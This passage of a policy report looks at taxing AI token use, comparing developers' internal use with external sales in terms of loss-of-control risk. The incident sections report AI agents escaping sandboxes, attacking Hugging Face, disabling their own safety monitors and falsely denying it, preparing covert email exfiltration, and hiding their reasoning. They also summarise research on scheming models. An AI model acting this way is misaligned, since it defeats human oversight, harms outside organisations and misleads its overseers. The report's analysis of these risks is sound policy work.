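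With some assumptions, this gives a rough share for April. Financial Express reports that Anthropic's headcount grew by about 170% in the year to September, so steady hiring would put it at about 4,000 in April. If each employee cost $30,000 a month, which is a guess, personnel expenses were $120 million that month. Revenue averaged $3.85 billion a month in that quarter, so internal use would have been about 3% of the combined value of internal use and sales.

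The internal share for September depends on when the growth happened. A 250-fold rise over eight months is close to a doubling every month. At that pace, internal use would have grown from $120 million in April to $3.84 billion in September. Revenue averaged $5.65 billion a month in the third quarter, so internal use would have been about 40% of the combined total. If most of the growth came before April and use only quadrupled afterwards, September's internal use was worth $480 million, or 8% of the combined total.

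Anthropic had enough computing for even the higher estimate. In the first half of the year, the company spent about 15 cents on serving customers for every dollar of revenue. At that rate, $3.84 billion of internal use a month would need about $560 million of computing. That is about a sixth of Anthropic's total computing bill in the third quarter, which was about $3.3 billion a month, judging by the nine-month increase that Financial Express reports. The same calculation for April gives $18 million, less than 2% of what the company was spending each month on training, research and internal use.

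Under H.R. 10044, as PRIA describes the formula, internal use raises a company's tax only when it is worth more than half of external sales. If September's ratio lasted a whole year, the 40% estimate would put internal use above that threshold, and the 8% estimate would put it far below.

Both estimates are uncertain. Flat-rate subscriptions and free accounts make revenue only a rough guide to customers' use. If staff use more expensive models than customers do, their share of tokens is smaller than their share of value. An unreleased model may have no customer price, in which case Anthropic must have chosen one. The total includes use by sales and operations staff as well as researchers, and it describes one company in a year of very fast growth. Still, Anthropic must have counted and priced its internal use to compare it with payroll, so at least one developer already has the number that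 a tax authority would need.

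## Judging where loss-of-control risk arises

How much it matters that a sales tax misses internal use depends on how risky that use is, as well as on how much of it there is. Let *s* be the internal share of all use, and suppose that an average internal token carries *r* times as much loss-of-control risk as an average external one. Internal use then carries more than half of the total risk when

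*r* > (1 − *s*)/*s*.

Rough estimates for Anthropic in September 2026 put *s* at 8% or 40%, depending on when its internal use grew. Internal use carries most of the risk if *r* is above 1.5 when *s* is 40%, or above 11.5 when *s* is 8%. Nobody has measured *r*, so a reviewer has to rely on arguments for expecting *r* to be high and on the incidents that developers have disclosed.

### The arguments of 2025

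Two publications made the case before there was much evidence for it. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, published the first in January 2025. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* criticises safety policies that concentrate on testing a model just before release. Such tests suit cars and toys, which mainly endanger the people who buy them. But a powerful AI model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company, because someone may steal it, an employee may misuse it, or the model may pursue goals nobody intended. In the last case, METR suggests, it could sabotage research, copy its own weights to outside hardware or persuade people to help it.

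Only the last of these dangers is loss of control. Any tax on use is also poorly suited to the risk of theft. METR points out that a developer can end the risk from using a model by switching it off, but thieves can still take the weights. The developer would owe no tax on a stored model because it processes no tokens.

Stix and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation Apollo Research, published a more detailed scenario in April 2025. They describe a "scheming" model, one that appears to cooperate while pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The company uses it for AI research, where it gradually gains computing power and permissions. By the time anyone notices, people may be unable to stop it. Stix and colleagues called their comparison of internal and external systems speculative.

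### Why an internal token might carry more risk

The most obvious difference is that staff often have a stronger model than customers do. A stronger model can get past barriers that stopped its predecessors. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* on 24 November that OpenAI and Anthropic had unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones, and had found in internal tests that these models were difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control. Her sources were more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. Some people in those debates want to keep frontier models for internal deployment only. A tax on sales would then miss the strongest models entirely.

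Portfolio's *Saját fejlesztőik is aggódnak az új AI-modellek miatt* (2026), a Hungarian article on the same report, objects that the report contains no comparable measurements of how well companies can control their models, so outsiders cannot easily judge the warnings. OpenAI has, however, made the general claim under its own name, writing in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. Greater capability is a reason to treat staff tokens differently from customer tokens only until customers have the same model.

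The same mistake does more harm when an AI system has privileged access. A customer's agent that misreads an instruction may damage the customer's files, while a developer's agent may damage the code that trains or monitors other models. Kwon and Casper add that an internal system may start other AI systems and change the code those systems depend on, so no single check, such as reviewing the internal system's output, covers everything it can affect.

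Internal models may also have fewer restrictions. Researchers sometimes use "helpful-only" models, which have not been trained to refuse harmful requests. Stix and colleagues expected companies to face pressure to weaken safeguards internally, because safeguards often reduce capability and internal use doesn't put customers' trust at stake. But refusal training mainly stops people from misusing a model, so its absence matters less when the danger comes from the model itself. Practice has also changed since 2025. OpenAI says it monitors every run of GPT-6 Astra, its September 2026 flagship, in full and uses an alignment evaluation that can block internal use. A reviewer therefore can't assume that internal safeguards are weaker at every developer.

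Long runs raise the risk per token only if later actions are riskier than earlier ones, or if people check less often. If each action has a 0.1% chance of going wrong, a job of 10 actions has about a 1% chance of at least one failure, and a job of 1,000 actions has a 63% chance. But a hundred separate jobs of 10 actions also have a 63% chance of at least one failure between them.

Some evidence suggests that actions later in a long run are riskier. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's models got worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that a model trained for long jobs often looked for a way around an obstacle where earlier models had stopped and returned to the user. Customers also run agents for long periods, so this is a difference of degree between internal and customer use.

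Of these mechanisms, a model's influence on its successors is the one least present in customers' use. A customer's agent does not normally write the code or the training data for the developer's next model. Stix and colleagues describe a loop in which a model helps to build a better one, which then takes over the research, and people understand less of the process each time. A hidden flaw could pass from one generation to the next. OpenAI said that Astra was its first model whose training other models had helped to supervise "in a significant role", according to Axios' *Welcome to the AGI era* (2026).

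A model corrupting its successor could perhaps cause more harm than any other mechanism, but it has the least evidence because none of the incidents described below involved it. It would also be hard to recognise in incident records. If a flaw that began in internal research first caused harm when customers used the next model, it would probably be listed as an external incident.

These mechanisms apply to only some internal use. An employee who asks a released model to shorten an email is using a model that customers also have, and gives it no special access. Maheshwari and colleagues therefore advise developers to focus their risk reports on the most capable or highest-risk internal model. But a small portion of dangerous use can still account for most of the average risk per internal token. If 10% of internal tokens were 100 times as risky as customers' tokens and the other 90% were only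 as risky as customers' tokens, *r* would be 10.9. Internal use would then account for most of the total risk if it made up 40% of all tokens, and slightly less than half if it made up 8%.

### Incidents during internal work

In a July 2026 post, OpenAI described unwanted behaviour by a long-running model that had already disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. OpenAI saw this behaviour during limited, monitored use inside the company, and earlier tests had not captured it.

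In one case, OpenAI told the model to post its results only on the company's internal chat, but the benchmark it was working on included instructions to post them publicly, and the model followed those. It spent about an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and then posted the results on a public website. In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem and evaded a security check that had blocked it.

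The known harm was slight. OpenAI quickly withdrew the public post, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries. The company paused internal access to the model. It then wrote new tests based on the failures, trained the model to follow its instructions for longer and added a monitor that reviews a whole run and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed some earlier failures, the new safeguards caught considerably more of them, and it judged the rest low in severity. It restored limited access and reported on 20 July that it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since then.

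OpenAI's AI agents have sometimes disabled their own monitoring. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that on 3 October an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol switched off alerts meant for OpenAI's security team during a coding job. It had been told not to send messages on the workplace chat app and apparently mistook the alerts for messages. On 6 October an agent running on GPT-6 Astra removed its own monitor while copying code, then told the programmer that it hadn't. OpenAI found several other cases of agents starting software with monitoring switched off.

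OpenAI said it had no "satisfying explanation" and was still investigating whether the agents had followed instructions too eagerly or tended to evade monitoring. For a tax designer, either answer supports the argument about privileged access, because customers' agents don't ordinarily work on OpenAI's security alerts. The same misunderstanding outside the company would have had a different and probably smaller effect.

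### Incidents in tests and training

The attack that drew the most attention in 2026 began while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities. In July, agents broke out of their test environments and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open-source models and datasets. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* dates the intrusion into Hugging Face's production systems to 11 to 13 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity inside its own systems only on 19 July, six days after the attack ended.

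METR's *Brief independent investigation*, published in August 2026, found that about 1,200 agents meant to work in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked. OpenAI likewise called their actions unintended and a by-product of trying to solve the test.

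Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, considers the attack a real loss of control. He said the agents also took over a large part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure. The attack also fits the middle definition used here, since OpenAI did not stop the agents before they broke into another company.

OpenAI paused some training after the attack, and in August it said many jobs involving Astra would stay paused until they met a stricter security standard. California, one of a dozen states suing OpenAI over its safety measures, cited the attack in a 17 November complaint.

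Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that three Anthropic models, including Mythos 5 and one internal model, had also broken into real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. Malicious software from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed the breaches on 30 July. On 31 August, it said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Cross (2026) reported in *AI Agents Broke Boundaries, Costing OpenAI $500K Daily* that a Google Gemini model also broke out of a test environment.

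OpenAI's September incident happened during training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens behaviour that scores well, so an agent may act on real computers while it is still learning. On 20 September, an agent in such a run got through a gap in its isolation and consulted an outside chatbot. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* reports that a monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later. But the automatic stop did not work as OpenAI expected, staff were unsure whether to end the run, and someone stopped it by hand two and a half hours later.

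The contact with the chatbot was minor compared with the Hugging Face attack, but the slow response shows that an operator can know about a problem and not stop it promptly. OpenAI paused training of its most powerful models for the second time in three months. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet. On 9 November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central system that can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds.

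*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026), published on 16 October, describes cases involving financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of them "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened. By early October, Cross reports, the company had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents and was spending $500,000 a day reviewing the records.

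### Which incidents a tax would have reached

In the table, internal work means jobs the developer wants done for its own business, which excludes runs meant to test or train the model. Several of the most serious cases occurred in such runs, so extending a sales tax to internal work would still not cover them.

| Incident | Setting | Tax on sales | Tax on internal work by unreleased models | Tax on every token the developer's servers process |
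|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-running model | Internal use, including an evaluation | No | Partly | Yes |
| Attack on Hugging Face | Evaluation | No | No | Yes |
| Anthropic's three breaches | Evaluation | No | No | Yes |
| OpenAI's September run | Training | No | No | Yes, if it covers tokens produced in training |
| Astra agent that removed its monitor | Internal coding | No | No, because customers already had access to Astra | Yes |

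Internal use and evaluation overlap in practice. OpenAI presents the long-running model's public post as something the company learned about from internal use, but also says the post happened during an internal evaluation. The same run could be taxable or exempt depending on which description the company gave the tax authority.

Another gap is that a tax ending at release would no longer have applied when one of Astra's agents removed a monitor inside OpenAI. Astra had begun to reach customers a month earlier, on 3 September.

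Only the broadest tax base covers all five cases. It also matches how OpenAI controls its own research. According to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), Control Room covers data processing, evaluations, the work agents do in training, and other research jobs. Whether a law should exempt safety tests is a separate question of definition.

Even if a flat tax per token had covered the test in the Hugging Face case, it would have given OpenAI almost no reason to run the test differently. Suppose, generously, that each of the 1,200 agents processed 20 million tokens a day for three days, or 72 billion tokens in total. At Mark Cuban's ceiling of 50 cents per million tokens, the tax would be $36,000, less than OpenAI spent every two hours in October on reviewing its agents' records.

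### Reasons to think external use is as risky

External use gives a model more chances to go wrong because it involves far more people and situations. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, separates research, internal deployment and external deployment, and describes the last as needing protection against "misuse and misalignment at scale". A fault that appears once in a million conversations might never appear among a developer's staff, but would appear regularly among a billion users.

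METR's essay partly agrees, noting in a footnote that testing before release can prevent many harms from outsiders, such as cybercrime and the spread of knowledge about weapons of mass destruction. These are mostly cases of misuse, in which the model does what its user wants, so they support taxing external use in general more than they support the argument about loss of control.

Released agents can also overstep their permissions without any malicious user. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data* reports that the security company NewCore found two of xAI's Grok Bot agents had tried 31 times in five days to get into apps on its employees' accounts. One owner told the bot four times not to act by itself, and the next morning it tried every app it had ever been connected to. None of the attempts reached employee data.

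The same article describes Meta's Muse agent reading an employee's private Signal messages. Meta called such cases isolated. Reuters found more than 24 complaints in Meta's internal posts about actions Muse took unprompted, so at least some of the people affected were the developer's own staff using its product. Whether they would count as internal users or ordinary consumers depends on the definition used.

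A study by researchers at Texas A&M University suggests that accidents like these are common enough to reproduce. According to HeadTopics' Japanese summary, *本番DB削除、単位違いの送金……AIエージェントの“やらかし”108件の再現性をテスト*, the team built offline copies of 108 reported security incidents with AI agents, each with a matching control version that lacked the suspected cause. A program checked files and data for evidence of the harm instead of relying on the agent's own account. The researchers reproduced the original harm in 96 cases, sometimes only after trying older or weaker models. The five leading models they tested repeated the mistakes at most about 30% of the time.

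In 62 of the 108 cases, no attacker was involved. Agents caused harm while trying to do their jobs, for example by deleting live databases or sending money in the wrong unit. Among 72 cases sorted by cause, the most common problems were acting on the wrong target (23) and having permission to take serious actions without checks or limits (21). Repeating a rule in the agents' instructions did not prevent most of the harm. AI developers are evidently not the only people who give agents dangerous permissions, but the code that trains or monitors a frontier model is a more consequential target than a customer's live database.

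Closer supervision is a stronger reason to doubt that internal tokens are riskier. A developer can record everything its own agents do and knows what they are meant to do. OpenAI says that another model monitors every reinforcement-learning job with a frontier model, and in September that monitor detected the problem within 15 minutes.

The record for 2026 is mixed, however. OpenAI took six days after the Hugging Face attack to detect suspicious activity, and months to find some other incidents. In its October cases, agents interfered with the monitors. Mills's sources also say the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it, which would make even complete records less useful.

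Watching a model and stopping it are also different abilities. Raj reports that OpenAI put Control Room in its research infrastructure because it considered the need greatest there. The systems that serve customers were already more centralised, and the company had tools for taking models offline. Before November, OpenAI may therefore have been better at watching its internal agents than its external ones, but less able to stop them. Control Room may since have made internal agents as easy to stop as external ones, although other developers may not have an equivalent.

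Developers' own ratings are less alarming than the list of incidents. Anthropic rated misalignment risk as "low" in its September 2026 system card, the safety document that accompanies a model. The people who made that judgement can see evidence that outsiders can't, but they also work for the company that wants to use and sell the model. In the same month, according to Portfolio, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger gave a personal estimate of more than 10% that AI will cause human extinction within a decade. The two judgements can be consistent, because a system card assesses a particular model and Hubinger was estimating the effect of ten years of progress.

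OpenAI's "Critical" rating for cybersecurity describes how much damage a model could do with its hacking abilities, not how likely it is to act against its operators' wishes. In August the company warned that Astra might reach that level in its safety framework, and in September it confirmed the rating. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, but neither company's rating compares the risk of an internal token with that of an external one.

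### Why incident counts cannot give the risk per token

A reviewer might hope to calculate *r* by dividing the number of incidents in each setting by the number of tokens. Suppose the public record contains *N*ᵢ internal and *N*ₑ external incidents, from *V*ᵢ and *V*ₑ tokens. If *d*ᵢ and *d*ₑ are the fractions of incidents that become public, then

*r* = (*N*ᵢ/*N*ₑ) × (*V*ₑ/*V*ᵢ) × (*d*ₑ/*d*ᵢ).

Only the first ratio can be calculated from the public record, and its value depends on what counts as an incident. The second requires volumes that developers do not disclose, and the third requires the number of unreported incidents.

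The table shows how much this matters by giving *r* for the two estimates of Anthropic's internal share, assuming that the public record contains equal numbers of internal and external incidents.

| Internal share of use | Internal incidents 10 times as likely to become public | Equally likely | Internal incidents a tenth as likely to become public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 1.15 | 11.5 | 115 |
| 40% | 0.15 | 1.5 | 15 |

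With the same number of incidents, an internal token could therefore be anywhere from about one-seventh to 115 times as risky as an external one. Internal incidents could plausibly be disclosed either more or less often than external ones. Developers monitor their own agents more closely than most customers do, so they catch more incidents, but they also decide which incidents to publish. A customer may never notice an agent's mistake, or may have good reason to complain about it in public.

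The published cases are also a small part of what companies are examining. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. OpenAI appears so often in the 2026 record partly because it publishes a series of reports on its models' misaligned behaviour, and a company that published nothing would look safer.

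Incidents are also hard to count. The Hugging Face attack could count as one incident or as about 700, one for each agent that took part. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but had never run them. A regulator could reasonably count that as an incident or leave it out. A simple count would also give equal weight to the removed monitor and the Hugging Face break-in, and no weight to a catastrophe that has not yet happened.

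A designer who wants to charge more for internal use therefore has to rely mainly on the mechanisms. These best justify a higher charge when a developer's strongest models run for long periods with access to training code or security systems. They give little support for charging more when staff use a released model for office work.

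## Working out how a tax on external use alone changes behaviour

A tax on token sales raises the cost of external use but not of internal use. Some customers then buy less, which frees up chips. If the developer gives those chips to its own researchers, some of the risk moves inside the company, where each token may be more dangerous. Faivre and Cen warn that a badly designed tax can leave loopholes that drive even more harmful activity. A simple economic model shows when a tax on external use would have this effect.

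### A model of diversion

Let each unit of external use cause harm *h*ₑ and each unit of internal use cause harm *h*ᵢ. The diversion rate, *d*, is the number of units by which internal use rises when a tax removes one unit of external use. It is negative if internal use falls too. Removing one external unit changes total harm by

−*h*ₑ + *d* × *h*ᵢ.

Total harm therefore rises when *d* is greater than *h*ₑ/*h*ᵢ. If internal use is five times as harmful as external use, the tax raises total harm when each lost unit of external use leads to more than a fifth of a unit of extra internal use.

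In an invented example, customers use 60 units and the developer's staff use 40, with *h*ₑ = 1 and *h*ᵢ = 5. Total harm is 60 + 200 = 260. A tax then cuts external use by 6 units.

| Diversion rate | External use | Internal use | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tax | 60 | 40 | 260 |
| −0.1 | 54 | 39.4 | 251 |
| 0 | 54 | 40 | 254 |
| 0.1 | 54 | 40.6 | 257 |
| 0.2 | 54 | 41.2 | 260 |
| 0.5 | 54 | 43 | 269 |
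| 1 | 54 | 46 | 284 |

When *d* is 0.5, total use falls from 100 units to 97 but harm rises from 260 to 269, so a government that counted only tokens would wrongly conclude that the tax had reduced harm.

The starting split between external and internal use doesn't affect the result. With 90 external units and 10 internal ones, the same tax at *d* = 0.5 still adds 9 to total harm. A reviewer can therefore work out whether a tax backfires without knowing the internal share, but needs to know how harmful the extra internal use is, which may differ from the average for internal use. If staff use the freed chips to summarise emails with a released model, each extra unit may do no more harm than a customer's. Total harm would then fall by 3 even at *d* = 0.5. If the chips go to research agents that can change training code, each extra unit could do much more harm than the internal average.

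The units also matter, because the tax frees chips rather than tokens. Suppose an unreleased model needs five times as much computing per token as the models customers use. The chips that produced 6 external tokens can produce only 1.2 internal ones, so *d* cannot exceed 0.2 if internal use grows only through freed chips. The calculation works in either tokens or chip-hours, provided that *d* and both measures of harm use the same unit.

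### The best tax when internal use is out of reach

If the government could tax both kinds of use, it would charge 1 per external unit and 5 per internal unit. If it can tax only external use, the best charge is usually no longer 1. *Second-Best Congestion Pricing in General Networks* (Verhoef, 2000) describes a familiar version of this problem, in which a toll road runs beside a free one. The toll reduces congestion on the toll road, but some drivers switch to the free road and slow traffic there. The best toll therefore generally differs from the cost that each driver on the toll road imposes on others.

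To find the best tax on external use, suppose the tax is already *t* per unit and the government raises it just enough to remove one more unit. The customer who gives up that unit valued it at about *t* more than it cost to supply, so society loses *t*. Society also avoids *h*ₑ of harm from external use but suffers *d* × *h*ᵢ of harm from the extra internal use. The developer gains almost nothing from that extra use, because it was already running its models until another unit was barely worth the cost. Raising the tax is worthwhile until the loss equals the net reduction in harm, which gives

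*t* = *h*ₑ − *d* × *h*ᵢ.

In the example, the best tax is 0.5 when *d* is 0.1 and zero when *d* is 0.2. When *d* is 0.5, the best tax is −1.5, which is a subsidy. The government would want customers to buy more in this case because each unit they buy causes harm of 1 but prevents harm of 2.5 by keeping chips away from internal work. When *d* is −0.1, the best tax is 1.5, more than the harm from external use, because the tax also reduces internal use.

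*The Case for Subsidizing Harm* (Schaffa and Jaqua, 2022) shows that subsidising a harmful activity can be the best policy when the government cannot properly tax a harmful substitute. It gives needle exchanges as an example of a harmful activity that governments subsidise. Its formula allows for any number of untaxable activities and adds up the harm from each one's response to the tax. A designer could therefore add a term for customers who stop buying tokens and run an open-weight model themselves.

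The formula assumes competitive markets. A developer that charges well above its costs has already reduced external use, much as a tax would. If its price before tax exceeds its cost by *m* per unit, a unit that a customer gives up because of the tax was worth *t* + *m* more to that customer than it cost to supply, so the best tax falls to *h*ₑ − *d* × *h*ᵢ − *m*.

Allcott and Rafkin (2020), in *Optimal Regulation of E-cigarettes*, use a similar formula with measured quantities. A tax on vaping could push people towards smoking, so the best rate depends on how readily they switch and how harmful each product is. Using surveys with 7.4 million responses, they found that, on average, vaping neither significantly replaced nor encouraged smoking. The 137 experts they consulted estimated, on average, that vaping is 37% as harmful as smoking. In their average simulation, the best tax was $3.73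 per millilitre of e-liquid. Under other plausible assumptions, with vaping only 5% as harmful as smoking and a stronger substitute for it, the best policy was a subsidy of $2.65.

Allcott and Rafkin's formula counts only the harm from smoking that cigarette taxes don't already cover. For AI, if the government can charge *t*ᵢ per unit of internal use, the best external tax becomes

*t* = *h*ₑ − *d* × (*h*ᵢ − *t*ᵢ).

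With *d* = 0.5, an internal tax of 3 would raise the best external tax from −1.5 to zero. With an internal tax of 5, the best external tax is 1 whatever *d* is. Even an internal tax that is too low therefore reduces the harm from misjudging *d*.

Economists who have studied similar problems recommend relief for the taxed activity only in some cases. Bernard, Fischer and Vielle (2001), in *Is There a Rationale for Rebating Environmental Levies?*, modelled two polluting industries, one of which the government could neither regulate nor tax. When the two industries' products were close substitutes, the best policy returned roughly all of the pollution tax to the regulated industry. When the products were complements, the best rebate was small, and in some cases it was better to tax the regulated industry's output further. If the government could tax the unregulated industry's output, even without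 measuring its pollution, a rebate was generally unjustified. For AI, the nearest equivalent to taxing that output would be a tax on something that rises with internal use, such as chip-hours.

A rebate can preserve the incentive to reduce harm. In a Swedish programme that Bernard and colleagues describe, companies paid a tax on their nitrogen oxide emissions and received the money back in proportion to their output, so a company still gained by polluting less per unit. Similarly, a government could charge more for risky kinds of external use, such as agents with broad permissions, and return the money to developers in proportion to the tokens they sell. Developers would then have a reason to make external use safer, without a general reason to move chips to internal use. This would work only if the government could measure which uses were riskier.

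### Leakage under partial regulation

Evidence from climate and energy policy shows that companies sometimes shift a regulated activity to places the rules don't cover, a response economists call leakage. Bartram, Hou and Kim (2022), in *Real effects of climate policy*, studied California's cap-and-trade programme, which made large emitters hold permits for their greenhouse gases. According to Fisher College of Business' *Cap-and-trade, but at what cost?*, their data covered 2,806 industrial plants and 511 listed companies from 2010 to 2015.

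Companies with limited access to finance moved output and emissions from California to similar plants with spare capacity in other states, and their total emissions rose. Companies with better access to finance neither shifted production this way nor reduced their total emissions. A tonne of greenhouse gas does the same harm in any state, so *d* can be measured in tonnes, and it must have been above 1 for the companies whose total emissions rose.

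A Chinese energy-saving programme produced a similar shift between companies with common owners. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Regulating Conglomerates*, found that regulated manufacturers cut output instead of becoming more energy-efficient, and moved some production to unregulated companies in the same group. An earlier version of the study, *Regulating Conglomerates in China*, attributed 40% of the regulated companies' lost output to these shifts, which is roughly equivalent to a diversion rate of 0.4. At that rate, the policy still reduces total harm, but by less, if production is equally harmful at both companies, and it increases total harm if production is five times as harmful at the unregulated company.

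The American Economic Association reports that the researchers think regulating whole corporate groups would have saved more energy. The same reasoning supports treating an AI developer and its research subsidiary as one taxpayer. However, the Chinese programme restricted energy use instead of charging for it, so it is better evidence that companies shift work within a group than of how strongly they respond to a tax.

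AI developers may also respond differently from manufacturers, which can move production to another state and still sell the same goods to the same customers. A developer that moves chips from customers to research stops serving those customers, so it will do this only if it has enough valuable internal work.

A closer parallel would be a developer that stops selling tokens to a software company and instead uses its model to write competing software. The tokens would become internal, so a tax on token sales would miss them, even though people would still be buying the software. Representative Casar's bill might tax some of this activity, because one of its two amounts depends on revenue from AI products.

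### What sets the diversion rate

When chips are scarce, *d* is likely to be higher. Suppose an hour on a chip earns a developer $10 from customers, after other costs, and would be worth $9.50 in research. The developer would sell the hour. If a tax cut the earnings from customers to $9, research would be worth more, and the developer would switch the chip to research. Anthropic says that customers want more computing than it can supply, so its researchers and customers are already competing for chips. But if customers are willing to pay the tax on top of their current bills, sales may barely fall and few chips will move.

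The developer could also use freed chips to train models, rent them to someone else or leave them idle. None of these adds to *d* unless the designer counts training as internal use. If another laboratory rents the chips to run its own unreleased model, internal use rises at that company. The developer's own records could then show no diversion even though the tax had caused some, so a reviewer needs a diversion rate for the whole industry.

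Lost revenue pushes *d* down. If a developer spends 15 cents on serving customers for every dollar of revenue, roughly as Anthropic did in the first half of 2026, a lost dollar of sales frees 15 cents' worth of computing but also removes 85 cents that could have paid for research and other costs. Let *a* be the share of the freed computing that goes to internal use, and *b* the share of the lost 85 cents that would have bought computing for internal use. Measured in computing, the diversion rate is then

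*d* = *a* − (85/15) × *b*.

If all the freed computing goes to internal use, *d* falls from 0.43 when *b* is 10% to −0.13 when *b* is 20%, reaching zero at about 18%. A developer that pays for research out of sales could therefore reduce internal use after losing customers, even if it gave every freed chip to its researchers. If investors replace the lost revenue, *b* is close to zero and this effect mostly disappears.

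The tax payments can have a similar effect. In the worked example, a tax of 1 per unit would collect 54 from the sales that remain. If the developer cannot pass that cost on to customers, it has less money for internal work. In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, Gordon and Patel argue that a tax that raises substantial revenue probably does little to slow AI, because it raises that revenue only if people keep using the taxed models. Such a tax would free few chips but take a lot of money, so *d* could be well below zero if developers bear the cost. The second-best formula would then be incomplete, because a developer short of cash would also give up research worth more than its cost.

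A permanent tax also makes some research less valuable. Developers use internal models partly to create products to sell later, and a tax on those sales reduces the expected return. The effect is smaller for research meant to keep a company ahead of its rivals or to make products that the tax does not cover.

These effects may take different amounts of time, because a developer can move chips between teams quickly but may need a year or more to change its research budget or its orders for new chips. The diversion rate could therefore be high at first and fall later. If *d* were 0.5 in the first year and −0.1 in the third, the tax in the example would raise harm to 269 before reducing it to 251, so a trial lasting a few months could make the tax look harmful by missing the later reduction.

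### The incentive to delay release

A tax that begins with the first sale also gives developers a reason to release models later. While a model stays internal, the developer can use it for research without showing competitors what it can do. This advantage probably shrinks as competitors catch up. The developer releases the model when another week of waiting is worth less than what a week of sales would earn after tax.

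Suppose releasing a model would add $100 million a week to revenue and $15 million to computing costs, for a profit of $85 million. Waiting is worth $125 million a week at first, and its value falls by $5 million each week. Without a tax, the developer releases the model after eight weeks. If the developer cannot pass the tax on to customers, a 10% tax on revenue reduces the weekly profit to $75 million, so the developer waits ten weeks.

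A short delay in releasing models can noticeably increase the share of time that staff have a stronger model than customers do. With a new release every 13 weeks, lengthening internal use before each release from six weeks to eight raises that share from 46% to 62%.

The effect on release timing depends on the type of tax. If customers switch from an old model to a new one at twice the price and use the same number of tokens, the developer owes twice as much under a percentage tax but the same amount under a tax per token. A tax per token therefore gives the developer an extra reason to delay release only if the new model increases the number of tokens sold. A one-off fee at release would have a weak effect on timing, because waiting only postpones the payment. At an interest rate of 6% a year, delaying a $100 million fee by a month saves about $500,000. A large fee could still persuade a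 developer never to release the model.

Competition limits how long a developer will delay a release, since a rival may release a similar model first and take its customers. Delay can reduce harm if the developer uses the time to test the model while customers keep using a weaker and probably safer one. It increases harm if staff use the extra weeks and chips for riskier work than customers would have done.

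### When harm does not follow volume

In the model, every extra unit of internal use adds the same harm, but loss of control could depend mainly on one critical run. Suppose a dangerous research run needs 42 units of internal use. In the worked example, the developer reaches only 40.6 units when *d* is 0.1, so the run does not happen, but reaches 43 when *d* is 0.5, so it does. A rise of 3 units could then cause far more harm than the 15 units the model predicts. If the run needs only 30 units, it happens with or without the tax, and the extra computing may add little danger. The formula cannot give a reliable tax rate in either case, and a safety rule for the run itself would be more useful.

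Even without a critical run, a flat token tax works poorly when some uses are much more harmful than others. Petrol taxes have a similar weakness as a way to reduce air pollution, because cars emit different amounts per litre. Knittel and Sandler (2018) found that even the best petrol tax recovered less than a third of the economic loss that the pollution caused.

The values of *d* used here are assumptions, and the true value would be hard to measure. Allcott and Rafkin could compare US states and counties that changed their e-cigarette taxes at different times. Their standard estimates suggested that people switched between vaping and smoking, but most of that effect disappeared once they allowed for existing trends. The trend at AI developers is much steeper. Anthropic's internal use grew more than 250-fold between January and September 2026, so it would probably have risen after a new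 tax even if *d* were zero or negative.

Sudden changes in customer demand would give a better test. If a large customer left unexpectedly, a developer's records of chip use could show how much of the freed computing capacity went to internal work over the following weeks. The effect of the lost revenue on the research budget would take much longer to appear.

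## Defining the internal use to be taxed

A tax on internal use needs a definition of which tokens count. If the definition is too narrow, risky work goes untaxed, and if it is too broad, the developer also pays tax on low-risk work such as summarising emails. In either case, the developer has a reason to describe its work in whatever way lowers its tax. Laws in California, New York and the European Union already mention internal use, but their wording may not suit a tax because legislators wrote them to obtain safety information rather than to raise revenue.

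### What existing laws cover

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. The act (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. Its duties on internal use apply only to "large" developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A stand-alone laboratory with no sales would have none of these duties, regardless of which models it ran internally.

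A large developer must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how it reviews risks before it releases a model or decides to "use it extensively internally". Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule of its choice, it must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. It must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and the state must include a question on its reporting form about whether internal use was involved. The summaries are not public. According to a California Assembly analysis, one change to the bill removed risk assessments for internal models from public disclosure.

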